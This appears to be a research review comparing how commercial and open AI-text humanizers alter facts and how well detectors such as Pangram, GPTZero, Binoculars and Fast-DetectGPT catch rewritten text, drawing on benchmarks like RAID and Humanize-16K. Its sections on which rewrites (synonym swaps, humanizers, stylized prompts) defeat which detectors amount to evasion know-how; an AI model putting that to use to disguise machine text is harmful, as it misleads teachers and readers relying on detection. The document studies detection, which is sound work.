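In *Humanized but Still True?* (November 2026), Wang, Zhu and Chen checked whether humanizers preserve numbers, dates, names and quoted text. They used the October 2026 cycle of a public leaderboard, in which 11 commercial humanizers each rewrote the same 33 AI-written texts, including essays, blog posts, business emails and news articles. A program extracted the details from each source text and looked for them in the rewrite. It compared numbers and dates by value, so "$1.9 billion" matched "1,900 million". It counted a name as kept if the surname or a standard acronym survived. Any passage of three or more words in quotation marks had to reappear word for word, apart from case and punctuation. Details that had changed or disappeared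 counted as altered.

Twenty of the 33 sources contained at least one such unit, and each tool altered something in 35% to 65% of them. In the September cycle, which used different source texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

| Kind of unit | Units in the 20 sources | Altered, lowest to highest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 56 | 2 to 13 |
| Names of people and organizations | 23 | 0 to 8 |
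| Spans in quotation marks | 15 | 11 to 15 |

The tools altered quoted spans the most, but only six of the 15 spans were statements by named people, from two news articles. The other nine included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion and placeholder achievements in a cover-letter template. Rewording a quotation from a named person may misquote them, but rewording a sample line doesn't make a text false. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the count for numbers and names alone. The share of documents with an altered number or name ranged from 11% to 58% across the 11 tools, and was still above 20% for ten of them.

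With only 20 documents per tool, the estimate for any single tool is quite uncertain. The 95% interval is 18% to 57% for a tool that altered 7 documents and 43% to 82% for one that altered 13. Because these intervals overlap, the audit provides much better evidence that all these tools change details than that some do so more often than others.

The same researchers tested four released versions of an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters on passages of US federal agency prose. Ninety of the passages contained checkable units, about seven per passage compared with five in the leaderboard texts. No version lost more than 2.8% of the numbers or 1.1% of the names. But each version reworded at least 12 of the 18 quoted spans, even though the prompt included an instruction to leave quotations unchanged. Thirteen of the 18 spans were statements by named people. The genres differ too much for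 a direct comparison with the commercial tools, but both the open and commercial tools handled quotations poorly.

### What an automated checker misses

No human checked the program's results. The AI assistant that wrote the program first labelled 40 pairs of texts without seeing its output, and agreed with all 33 of its flags. A different AI system then audited 20 pairs and confirmed 26 of 31 flags, or 84%. Two of the five disputed flags marked exact conversions, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years", which the rules count as alterations. In another case, the program mistook a product name for an organization.

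The checker can also count a lost value as retained, because it looks for the value anywhere in the rewrite, regardless of what it describes. One source advised readers to "rest 2–3 days before the event", and the rewrite told them to take it easy the day before. The checker counted the number 2 as retained because the rewrite mentioned "a second ride" elsewhere. In another text, the rewrite changed "30–40%" to "30–50%", and the checker counted 40 as retained because of the phrase "40 miles".

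The design also excludes additions, because the program starts from the units in the source. An invented citation like the one to "Westwood, 2013" would not count against a tool. The 35% to 65% range therefore measures how often specified details from the source were not preserved. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often a humanized text contains an error.

### Accuracy and evasion

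Wang and colleagues' test of the 11 commercial tools did not establish a trade-off between evading detectors and preserving facts, which heavier rewriting might be expected to produce. They measured evasion as the average probability of "human" from seven commercial detectors. The rank correlation between keeping the units and evading detectors was −0.46 (95% interval −0.65 to 0.08), where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no relationship. They had decided beforehand to accept a trade-off only if the correlation was −0.5 or lower and the interval excluded zero, and neither condition held.

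The result is consistent with a moderate trade-off between evasion and accuracy, but 11 tools and 33 texts are too few to establish one. Low evasion does not guarantee accuracy, since the two tools that evaded detectors least still altered details in 55% and 45% of the documents. Retention and evasion were both nearly constant across the four versions of the open model, so that comparison shows no sign of a trade-off either.

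The way detectors score text may explain the weak link. A number is only one or a few tokens among several hundred, and a wrong year may be about as predictable as the right one, so changing it hardly affects a score that depends on the whole passage. A tool can also change the score a lot by altering connecting phrases, adjectives and sentence openings without changing any facts.

### Shorter words and longer texts

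Karr and colleagues measured changes in vocabulary and length in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026). They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Gemini 3 Flash produce three AI versions of each. They passed all 2,568 texts, including the originals, through one commercial humanizer at one setting. The averages below therefore combine its effects on published abstracts, which made up a quarter of the input, and on AI-generated ones.

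| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words of ten or more characters | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| Words from the Academic Word List | 15.7% | 12.1% |
| Type-token ratio (different words ÷ all words) | 0.700 | 0.605 |
| Words per text | 180 | 229 |
| Words per sentence | 23.6 | 28.4 |

The share of long words fell in 88% of the texts and the share of academic words in 83%. Academic words are those on the Academic Word List, a standard list of 570 word families common in scholarly writing. The share of words containing digits stayed at 1.7%. Very short sentences became only slightly more common, so the tool was not mainly breaking prose into fragments.

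The fall in long and academic words matters for trained classifiers because, before humanizing, the 2023–2025 texts with more of these words scored higher on both Pangram and GPTZero, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. Classifiers might learn this association because language models tend to use longer words than people do. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports this for every model tested, on every dataset. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also finds longer words in scientific text modified by language models, and more stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") in human writing. In van Nuenen's experiment, ordinary rewriting made words 8.5% longer on average. The humanizer that Karr and colleagues tested had the opposite effect.

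The drop in vocabulary variety is harder to interpret because the type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer. Writers keep reusing words like "the" and "results", so each additional sentence adds fewer new ones. The averages work out to about 126 different words out of 180 before humanizing and 139 out of 229 afterwards. If half of the 49 extra words had been new, the ratio would still have dropped to about 0.66, so length alone could account for a good part of the fall. Van Nuenen used MTLD, a measure of variety that depends less on length, and found that ordinary rewriting raised the score by 53%.

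Length directly affects some detectors. Fast-DetectGPT scores rise with length, so a text that is 27% longer would score about 13% higher if its averages per token stayed the same. A humanizer that lengthens a text would therefore make it look more like AI writing to that detector, unless the changes in wording lowered the score enough to offset the increase.

### Why the shifts don't reveal how the tool works

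Another humanizing method had the opposite effect on variety. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to make machine-written text sound more human over three rounds. The share of different verbs among all verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. Their one RoBERTa detector still flagged 95% of the texts. Length complicates this comparison too, because the rewrites averaged only 18 verbs, against 50 in the machine text, and shorter texts tend to repeat verbs less.

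Creanga and Dinu also show that variety and predictability are separate signals. In 200 texts, machine writing was more predictable than human writing, with a GPT-2 perplexity of 30 against 40, but harder to compress with gzip, which saves space by finding repeated strings. They suggest that language models choose probable continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. A humanizer that reduces variety may therefore affect a trained classifier without affecting a likelihood-based detector.

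Karr and colleagues are inconsistent about how the proprietary humanizer evades detection. In the main text, they say that the shifts don't establish the mechanism, but in an appendix they suggest that the humanizer works largely by diluting the academic and technical vocabulary that detectors associate with AI. Their evidence is a correlation of about 0.30 to 0.40 between the changes in these features and the changes in detector scores, so scores tended to fall more for texts that lost more long words.

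The drop in detector scores and the drop in long words may be correlated simply because both depend on the original text. After humanizing, almost every text scored close to zero, so the size of the score drop was nearly the same as the original score. Texts with high original scores tended to contain more long words, so they had more of them to lose. The two drops would then be correlated even if detectors were responding to something else. The rewrites also changed far more than the features in the table, and any of the unmeasured changes could have lowered the scores.

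One could test the explanation by changing only the share of long words in a set of texts and scoring them again. Even a clear result would show how the detectors respond to long words, but not how the humanizer removes them. The humanizer could use a dictionary of simpler synonyms, a language model instructed to write plainly, or a language model trained on human prose.

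## How much does rewriting weaken open detectors?

The best-known evidence that rewriting defeats detectors is *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (March 2023). Krishna, Song and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model and passed AI texts through it once. DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of the original texts at a 1% false-positive rate but only 4.6% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning. On an automatic similarity measure, 94% were at least as close to their source as an average pair of human paraphrases are to each other.

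These figures come from the heaviest paraphrasing setting and from text by GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. At the lightest setting, DetectGPT still caught 28.7%. GPT-2 XL was the only one of the three generators on which DetectGPT worked well before paraphrasing. On unparaphrased text from the newer models, it caught 14.3% of the texts by the open model OPT-13B and none of those by GPT-3.5. On the GPT-2 XL texts, heavy paraphrasing cut the detection rate of GPTZero, then a likelihood-based detector, from 13.9% to 1.2%. The rate for OpenAI's trained classifier fell less, from 21.6% to 14.8%.

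### Paraphrasing and synonym swaps on RAID

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars came out after that experiment, and the same paraphrasing model hardly affects them on the RAID benchmark. Dugan and colleagues used it to paraphrase the benchmark's AI texts and, as a separate condition, replaced some words with synonyms that fit the context. They kept each detector's threshold at the level that flagged 5% of unaltered human texts, so any change in the detection rate comes only from the changes to the AI texts.

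| Detector | Type | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Synonyms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Likelihood-based | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood-based | 73.6% | 71.8% | 34.0% |
| GLTR | Likelihood-based | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| RADAR | Trained, open | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| RoBERTa-large (GPT-2) | Trained, open | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% |

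On a sample of RAID texts, Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing changed the performance of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT by less than two points, while synonym swaps lowered it by 36 and 40 points, respectively. The swaps were the lighter edit, changing about a fifth of the words and staying closer to the source's meaning than paraphrasing did (an embedding similarity of 0.92, against 0.87).

The trained classifiers behaved differently. RADAR lost three or four points under either change, and the old GPT-2 classifier caught far more rewritten texts than unaltered ones. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the GPT-2 classifier did better because the models that did the paraphrasing and picked the synonyms are about as old as GPT-2 and learned from similar data. The rewriting may therefore have made the texts more like the classifier's training examples.

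GPTZero lost 2.5 points under paraphrasing and 5.5 under synonym swaps when the researchers queried it in January 2024. Of the other commercial products, Originality.ai rose from 85.0% to about 97% under both changes, while Winston fell from 71.0% to 52.6% under paraphrasing and to 63.6% under synonym swaps.

Preparation helps detectors less against paraphrasing and synonym swaps than against most other changes. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition on RAID in which the teams had the code that produced the altered texts. They easily handled changes such as extra spaces or missing articles, but paraphrases and synonyms remained among the three hardest alterations.

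### The same rewriting at 1% false positives

Paraphrasing weakens detectors somewhat at a stricter threshold. Shill and Nandi re-scored 720 AI texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, setting each threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

| Detector and measure | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Synonyms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, detection rate | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Binoculars, AUROC | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
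| Fast-DetectGPT, detection rate | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

Paraphrasing lowered both detectors' detection rates but raised their AUROC. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose seven of ten AI texts score above every human text and three score below every human text, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. If, after rewriting, six score above every human text and the other four score above 95% of human texts, the AUROC rises to 0.98. But those four are still below a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed, so the detection rate falls from 70% to 60%. Shill and Nandi report that paraphrasing did make the AI scores more uniform.

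The pattern doesn't hold consistently across other collections. Shill and Nandi repeated the test on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from four 2023 chat models. The same paraphrasing model raised Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 78% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 65% to 72%, but translating the text into another language and back cut the rates to 9% and 7%. Different kinds of paraphrasing can therefore have opposite effects. Shill and Nandi limit their conclusion to paraphrasing that isn't designed to evade detectors, and note that systems built for evasion can still bring detection close to zero.

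The generator mattered more than the rewriting. On unaltered RAID texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 for one ChatGPT setting and 0.43 for MPT, an open base model whose text was randomly sampled. That gap of 0.57 is about three times the 0.18 that Binoculars lost to synonyms, the change that hurt it most. Average scores on RAID therefore depend heavily on which models it includes, and all eleven date from 2023 or earlier. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a new detector, still uses RAID as its main test of robustness but acknowledges that the benchmark covers only the generators and alterations available in 2024.

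### Before and after humanizing: Humanize-16K

RAID contains no output from commercial humanizers. Bao and colleagues built Humanize-16K (June 2026) to fill that gap. They collected 2,000 human texts in each of four genres: student essays, introductions to scientific papers, creative writing and news. For half of these texts, one of six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a counterpart from the same title or prompt. They then had every AI text humanized, which gives 8,000 human texts, 4,000 AI texts and 4,000 humanized ones. Half of the collection is for development and half for testing.

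The humanized texts come from three sources:

- Five hired annotators edited 250 texts by hand and changed more than half of each.
- Three commercial humanizers produced 765.
- Language models with one of two rewriting prompts produced the rest, which by subtraction is about 3,000.

So despite the benchmark's name, roughly four fifths of its humanized texts didn't pass through a product that anyone sells as a humanizer.

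| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Detection at 1% false positives, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.913 | 0.627 | 81% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 0.916 | 0.629 | 83% | 30% |
| RADAR | 0.838 | 0.729 | 5% | 3% |
| RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | 0.664 | 0.560 | 8% | 0% |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars lost more than half of their detections. Their results were nearly identical because both ran on the same pair of Falcon models. RADAR kept the highest AUROC of the four after humanizing, but it was useless at a 1% false positive rate before and after.

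Fast-DetectGPT still separated some humanized texts from human writing, but not most of them. At the threshold that flags 1% of human texts, it detected 31% of the humanized texts. Those texts contribute about 0.31 of the overall AUROC of 0.627. The remaining 0.32 comes from the other 69%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.46 within that group. A humanized text that escaped detection was thus slightly less likely than not to score higher than a random human text, so lowering the threshold would catch few more humanized texts without flagging many human writers.

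The humanizing method explains part of the split. Bao and colleagues found that commercial tools weakened detection the most, often defeating Fast-DetectGPT outright, while hand-edited texts remained easy to detect even though the editors had changed more than half of the content. The finding about human editors is based on only 250 texts, all edited by native Chinese speakers following fixed instructions, so it may not hold for a student reworking an essay. The source model also mattered. On a mixture of unaltered and humanized texts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.78 for five of the six models but 0.49 for GPT-4o.

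Bao and colleagues designed the benchmark to test their new detector, which uses Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars as a component, so a weak baseline makes their improvement look larger. But three of the six researchers also created Fast-DetectGPT, and the team ran it with stronger Falcon models instead of the older, smaller ones that RAID used. Masrour and colleagues independently found that many existing detectors miss humanized text, which supports the direction of the result. The test set has about 2,000 human texts for each comparison, so the 1% threshold depends on roughly 20 of them.

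### Ninety-two federal passages

In one experiment, humanizing had the opposite effect. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, November 2026) tested detection on 92 human-written passages of 80 to 300 words, taken from 68 articles by US federal agencies. An AI model rewrote each passage, and the four versions of the open humanizer from the paper's fact-checking audit then each rewrote the AI draft. This produced 92 AI drafts and 368 humanized texts with the same content as the originals.

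| Detector | AUROC, AI drafts | AUROC, humanized | Detection at 5% false positives, AI drafts | Humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 8% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 | 5% | 8% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 0.44 | 0.66 | 4% | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 4% | 5% |
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 | 73% | 57% |

Humanizing made the texts easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to tell from human writing, but only because both had done so poorly on the original AI drafts. Their 95% intervals for the drafts include 0.5, which is chance. Even after this improvement, Binoculars caught 8% of the humanized texts at a threshold that flagged 5% of the human ones, which is too few to be useful.

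The unusual AI drafts explain much of the detectors' poor initial performance. A model produced each draft by rewriting a human passage, with instructions to exaggerate the style of AI prose. It was told to start most sentences with a connective such as "Furthermore", turn verbs into noun phrases, hedge claims, avoid contractions, write sentences of 22 to 30 words, and make the text 20% to 40% longer than the original. Human readers would probably find such text easy to spot, since it contains most of the habits that people associate with chatbots. The two likelihood-based detectors had trouble with it because they measure only predictability.

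Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than chance on rewrites by the newest models, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These models rewrote 38 of the passages, which came from 2026 news items, speeches and press releases. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.47) and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39 (0.29 to 0.47). Both intervals are below 0.5, which means the detectors tended to rate the AI rewrites as more human than the human originals. Reversing their verdicts would have improved the results on these passages but made them much worse on ordinary AI text.

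Jev, the only detector that remained useful on humanized text, is a general-purpose model that chooses between options and gives a probability for each. The researchers asked it who had produced the text. Humanizing lowered its AUROC, but it still caught 57% of the humanized texts at a 5% false-positive rate. At its natural threshold of 0.5, however, it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

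The experiment covers one genre and one humanizer, and 38 passages is a small sample. A 5% false-positive rate on 92 human texts means four or five texts, and the researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used for evaluation. They also concede that some of the 2026 originals may have had help from AI. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did much better in a pilot, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84. The pilot's 30 texts included output from commercial humanizers but no human versions of the same content. Part of the separation in less closely matched tests may therefore come from differences in subject and genre.

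Humanizing moved detector scores in opposite directions on Humanize-16K and the federal texts, but both ended at a similar, mediocre level. In Humanize-16K, scores fell from about 0.91 on freely generated text to 0.63. On the federal passages, they rose from about 0.55 to between 0.65 and 0.69. The human texts and humanizers were different, so this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if rewriting replaced much of the original signal with the rewriter's.

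### Why rewriting can move a score either way

Rewriting can raise or lower a likelihood-based score, depending on how predictable the new words are to the scoring model. In the hypothetical 100-token passage used earlier, uncommon synonyms lowered the log-probability to −238 and the Fast-DetectGPT score from 3.33 to 0.56. Suppose a language model then rewrites the passage with more probable words, raising the log-probability to −215, with an expected value of −243 and a standard deviation of 12. Fast-DetectGPT now gives 28 ÷ 12 = 2.33, and Binoculars gives 2.15 ÷ 2.43 = 0.88, which is back on the AI side of its default threshold.

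Experiments support both parts of this account. Shill and Nandi measured how far synonym swaps moved each text's score, as a share of the gap between the average human and the average AI text. On Binoculars, the swaps moved AI texts towards the human side by 0.74 of that gap and human texts by 0.30. Shill and Nandi attribute the difference to AI text consisting largely of highly probable words, where swapping in a less likely word lowers the probability most. This explanation is plausible and follows from the formula, but they measured only the shift and didn't test its cause.

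There is direct evidence that a language model leaves its own traces in text it rewrites. Shill and Nandi also paraphrased the human texts. At the threshold that flagged 1% of the original human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased ones and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. When they compared paraphrased AI texts with paraphrased human texts, Binoculars' AUROC was 0.81, lower than the 0.85 for unaltered texts. The rise to 0.93 had therefore come from comparing paraphrased texts with unparaphrased ones. Detectors also still catch most texts when a model rewrites its own output. Perrone and Romano found that, at a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 78.3% of these texts, down from 91.2% before rewriting, and Binoculars caught 83.0%, down from 93.5%.

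In a further test, Shill and Nandi made five paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 AI texts and scored those instead of the originals. Fast-DetectGPT's average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for the AI texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for the human ones, so both groups looked more human to the detector. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that paraphrasing makes text look more machine-like, and they don't reconcile the two.

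The below-chance scores on the federal drafts have no established explanation. Wang and colleagues tested whether layout was responsible, because the AI drafts had more paragraph breaks than the originals. After they collapsed all line breaks and spaces, Binoculars' score fell further, from 0.37 to 0.31, and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.39 to 0.30, so paragraph breaks did not cause the low scores.

They leave length open as a possible explanation, since the AI texts were 6% to 30% longer, but the detectors' formulas make it a weak one. Extra length at the same averages per token pushes a Fast-DetectGPT score further from zero and leaves a Binoculars score unchanged, so it can't by itself turn an AI-like score into a human-like one. Length could still matter indirectly if the added sentences were unusually hard or easy to predict.

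The stylized prompt is a likelier cause, though equally untested. A model that has to turn verbs into nouns and keep every sentence between 22 and 30 words can't always use its most probable wording. The detector scores the text without the prompt, so it may rate this forced wording as human. The human originals may also contribute, because press releases and official speeches reuse set phrases, and text that the scoring model predicts easily is rated as more AI-like. If the prompt is the cause, the humanizer raised the AUROC by replacing the forced wording with wording that was more predictable to the scoring model. One could test this by having the same models rewrite the same passages with a plain request to reword them, and scoring both versions.

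## Do commercial detectors hold up better against humanizers?

On the same rewritten texts, commercial detectors have usually caught more than Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT, but how much more depends on the product and the humanizer. In three tests from 2025, Pangram caught at least 90% of the rewritten texts, while GPTZero caught between a quarter and three quarters of them. In a fourth test, from August 2026, both caught about 4% or less.

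### Commercial and open detectors on the same texts

Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, compared GPTZero, Binoculars and RADAR with two versions of their own classifier. They used student essays from seven collections, ranging from American middle-school writing to essays by Asian undergraduates learning English. For each human essay they generated a matching AI essay, as they had for Pangram's training data. They then rewrote the AI essays with tools from the top tier of their audit, because fluent rewrites are the hardest to spot by eye. Three of the eight tools in that tier are paraphrasers, so some of the "humanized" essays probably came from a paraphraser instead of a humanizer.

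| Detector | AI essays caught at 5% false positives | Humanized essays caught at 5% | AI essays caught at default threshold | Humanized essays caught at default | Human essays flagged at default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| RADAR | 3.3% | 5.1% | 70.7% | 79.3% | 51.9% |
| Pangram's classifier, no humanized text in training | 100% | 95.7% | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
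| Pangram's classifier, some humanized text in training | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

At a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero caught about twice as many humanized essays as Binoculars. The paper's margins of error are consistent with a sample of roughly 750 humanized essays, so the 32-point gap between the two detectors is very unlikely to be due to chance.

At their default thresholds, GPTZero detects 34.5% of the humanized essays and Binoculars detects 29.7%. GPTZero also flags fewer human essays, 1.5% compared with 5.4%. A university using GPTZero's default would still have missed about two in three of these humanized essays. RADAR detects the most humanized essays of the three at its default threshold, but only because it flags more than half of all essays, including the human ones.

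Pangram's first classifier caught 95.7% of humanized essays at a 5% false positive rate, even though its training data included none. GPTZero is also a trained classifier, so the method alone doesn't explain why GPTZero lost 40 points and Pangram lost 4.

Pangram's staff chose the tools, generated the essays and scored their own product against a rival's, so outside confirmation is useful. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) provide some in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They ran five detectors on 300 newspaper and magazine articles in five batches, each with 30 human articles and 30 AI articles written to the same titles and lengths. In one batch, GPT-4o's articles were paraphrased once. In the last, OpenAI's o1-pro was told to avoid typical signs of AI writing. Russell and colleagues call these articles humanized, but no humanizer rewrote them.

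| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, "humanized" | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 30 of 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27 | 3 of 150 |
| Pangram, humanizer setting | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 4 |
| GPTZero | 30 | 29 | 30 | 23 | 14 | 1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 30 | 29 | 17 | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| Binoculars | 30 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| RADAR | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

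These counts come from the results for each batch, which don't quite match the paper's overall averages. The paper gives Fast-DetectGPT an overall detection rate of 80.0%, for example, but the five batches average 72.7%. GPTZero's overall figure is also slightly too high, at 85.3% instead of 84.0%.

Both commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught every paraphrased article, while the two likelihood-based detectors missed about 40%. On the last batch, Pangram was clearly ahead of the other detectors. GPTZero caught twice as many articles as Fast-DetectGPT, but with only 30 articles their 95% intervals overlap (30% to 64% for GPTZero, 12% to 41% for Fast-DetectGPT). On o1-pro's ordinary articles, Fast-DetectGPT did slightly better than the commercial GPTZero. Five people who often use AI for writing judged the same articles, and their majority vote was right on all 60 in the last batch.

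### Differences among commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas ran a much larger test, though without Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT. Their 1,992 human passages date from before 2020 and cover six genres, but about half are excerpts from novels. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching set of 1,992 passages. The researchers scored all the passages with Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and the old GPT-2 RoBERTa classifier, then ran every AI passage through one commercial humanizer at its default setting and scored the humanized versions.

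The table gives the lowest and highest rates across genres and, for AI text, across generators. Novel excerpts and résumés average 800 to 1,000 words, news articles and blog posts 200 to 460, and product and restaurant reviews 80 to 130.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Humanized novels and résumés missed | Humanized news and blogs missed | Humanized reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
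| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 0% | 0–3.7% | 1.0–5.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2.4–9.9% | 2.3–7.4% | 3.5–20.7% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% | 25.5–77.3% | 35.3–58.5% | 56.0–67.8% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 15.1–47.5% | 15.5–95.0% | 23.0–58.0% |

Before humanizing, all three commercial detectors made few errors of either kind. Afterwards, GPTZero missed more than half of the texts in 18 of the 24 combinations of genre and generator. That agrees with what Pangram's staff found for GPTZero on student essays, and Jabarian and Imas report no vendor funding or conflicts of interest. Originality.ai held up much better, though it missed about 20% of the restaurant reviews by each of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Those two figures are based on at most 100 reviews each, and it missed under 5% of the reviews by the two Claude models.

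Part of Originality.ai's good result may be due to tuning. Jabarian and Imas set a threshold for each detector and genre by maximizing Youden's J on the unaltered texts. They probably used the same thresholds on the humanized texts, although they don't state this. Originality.ai's tuned threshold for novels was 0.003. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of the unaltered Claude Opus 4 texts, but in the humanizer results it missed only 3% to 5% of that model's texts. A customer with no labelled texts to tune on would probably keep a threshold closer to 0.5 and miss more.

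Pangram's result on long texts doesn't have this weakness. Its tuned threshold for novels rounds to 1.0, the strictest possible, yet Pangram missed none of the 4,000 humanized excerpts. Its thresholds for reviews were very low (0.002 and 0.008), so those results are more open to doubt.

### A test that defeated both Pangram and GPTZero

Karr and colleagues, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, reached the opposite conclusion about Pangram. They scored 642 published abstracts and three AI versions of each with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, both at a threshold of 0.50, before and after humanizing. One version was a rewrite by a model given only the abstract, one was a rewrite by a model also given the full article, and one was a new abstract written from the article. The published abstracts date from 2013–2015, before modern chatbots, and 2023–2025, when some authors may have had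 AI help.

| Detector and period | AI versions missed before | AI versions missed after | 95% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2013–2015 | 19.4% | 98.5% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Pangram, 2023–2025 | 13.5% | 96.6% | 95.2–97.8% |
| GPTZero, 2013–2015 | 44.2% | 96.0% | 94.6–97.3% |
| GPTZero, 2023–2025 | 38.4% | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The miss rates before humanizing look high because two of the three AI versions started from a human abstract, and the detectors missed many of the lighter rewrites. On entirely new AI abstracts, which most closely match the AI texts in the other tests, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 unaltered abstracts from 2013–2015, so Pangram in particular worked well before humanizing.

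After humanizing, whether a human or an AI had written the source made little difference to how often a text was flagged. Among texts from 2013–2015, Pangram flagged 0.3% of the humanized human abstracts and 1.5% of the humanized AI versions, while GPTZero flagged 1.3% and 4.0%. Both detectors therefore missed the humanizer's rewriting in nearly all of these texts. By contrast, ordinary paraphrasing by a language model often makes human text look more like AI to Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

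Karr and colleagues also asked GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose model, to judge each text. It caught 70% to 80% of the humanized AI versions, slightly more than before humanizing, but it also flagged 47% of the unaltered abstracts from 2013–2015, which is too many false positives.

The two commercial detectors also agreed with each other less after humanizing. The rank correlation between their scores fell from 0.72 to 0.10 for the older abstracts and from 0.74 to 0.19 for the newer ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between verdicts beyond chance, fell from 0.50 to 0.20 and from 0.54 to 0.22, respectively.

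After humanizing, Pangram and GPTZero mostly gave the same wrong answer, even though the kappa and rank correlation between them fell. The flag rates and kappa for the older abstracts imply that the two detectors gave the same verdict on about 74% of texts before humanizing and about 96% afterwards. Kappa fell because two detectors that label nearly everything human will agree on most texts by chance alone. The rank correlation fell because nearly all the scores were close to zero, where small differences in rank mean little. Checking a humanized text with a second commercial detector would therefore have added almost nothing.

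Pangram and GPTZero agree fairly well on ordinary text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.76. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. The sample left out articles on which Pangram was unsure, which probably raised the agreement.

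### Scores on a public leaderboard

The October 2026 leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used to check facts also includes seven commercial detectors' scores for the rewrites. Averaged over texts and detectors, the probability that a text was human-written ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 depending on the humanizer. Nine of the eleven humanizers averaged 0.60 or more, and the other two averaged below 0.20.

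Most humanizers got past most of the commercial detectors most of the time, but two got past few of them. An average over seven detectors doesn't show whether any one of them held up. An average of 0.60 could come from four detectors that were completely fooled and three that were rarely fooled. The leaderboard also has no human texts of the same kinds, so it gives no false-positive rates.

It isn't clear who runs the leaderboard. Wang and colleagues credit the data only to AI Humanizer Benchmark, an account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The account name doesn't identify a person or company, so a vendor could be behind it.

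### Why the results conflict

GPTZero did badly in every test of rewritten text designed to pass as human, so the real conflict is about Pangram.

| Test | Texts | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed | Binoculars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues, default thresholds | Student essays, top-tier tools | 2.5% | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Six genres, one humanizer | 0–5% | 26–77% | Not tested |
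| Russell and colleagues | Articles, prompted model | 3–10% | 53% | 93% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts, one humanizer | 96.6–98.5% | 96.0–96.1% | Not tested |

Text length is an unlikely explanation. The abstracts averaged about 230 words after humanizing, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized reviews, which are much shorter than the abstracts.

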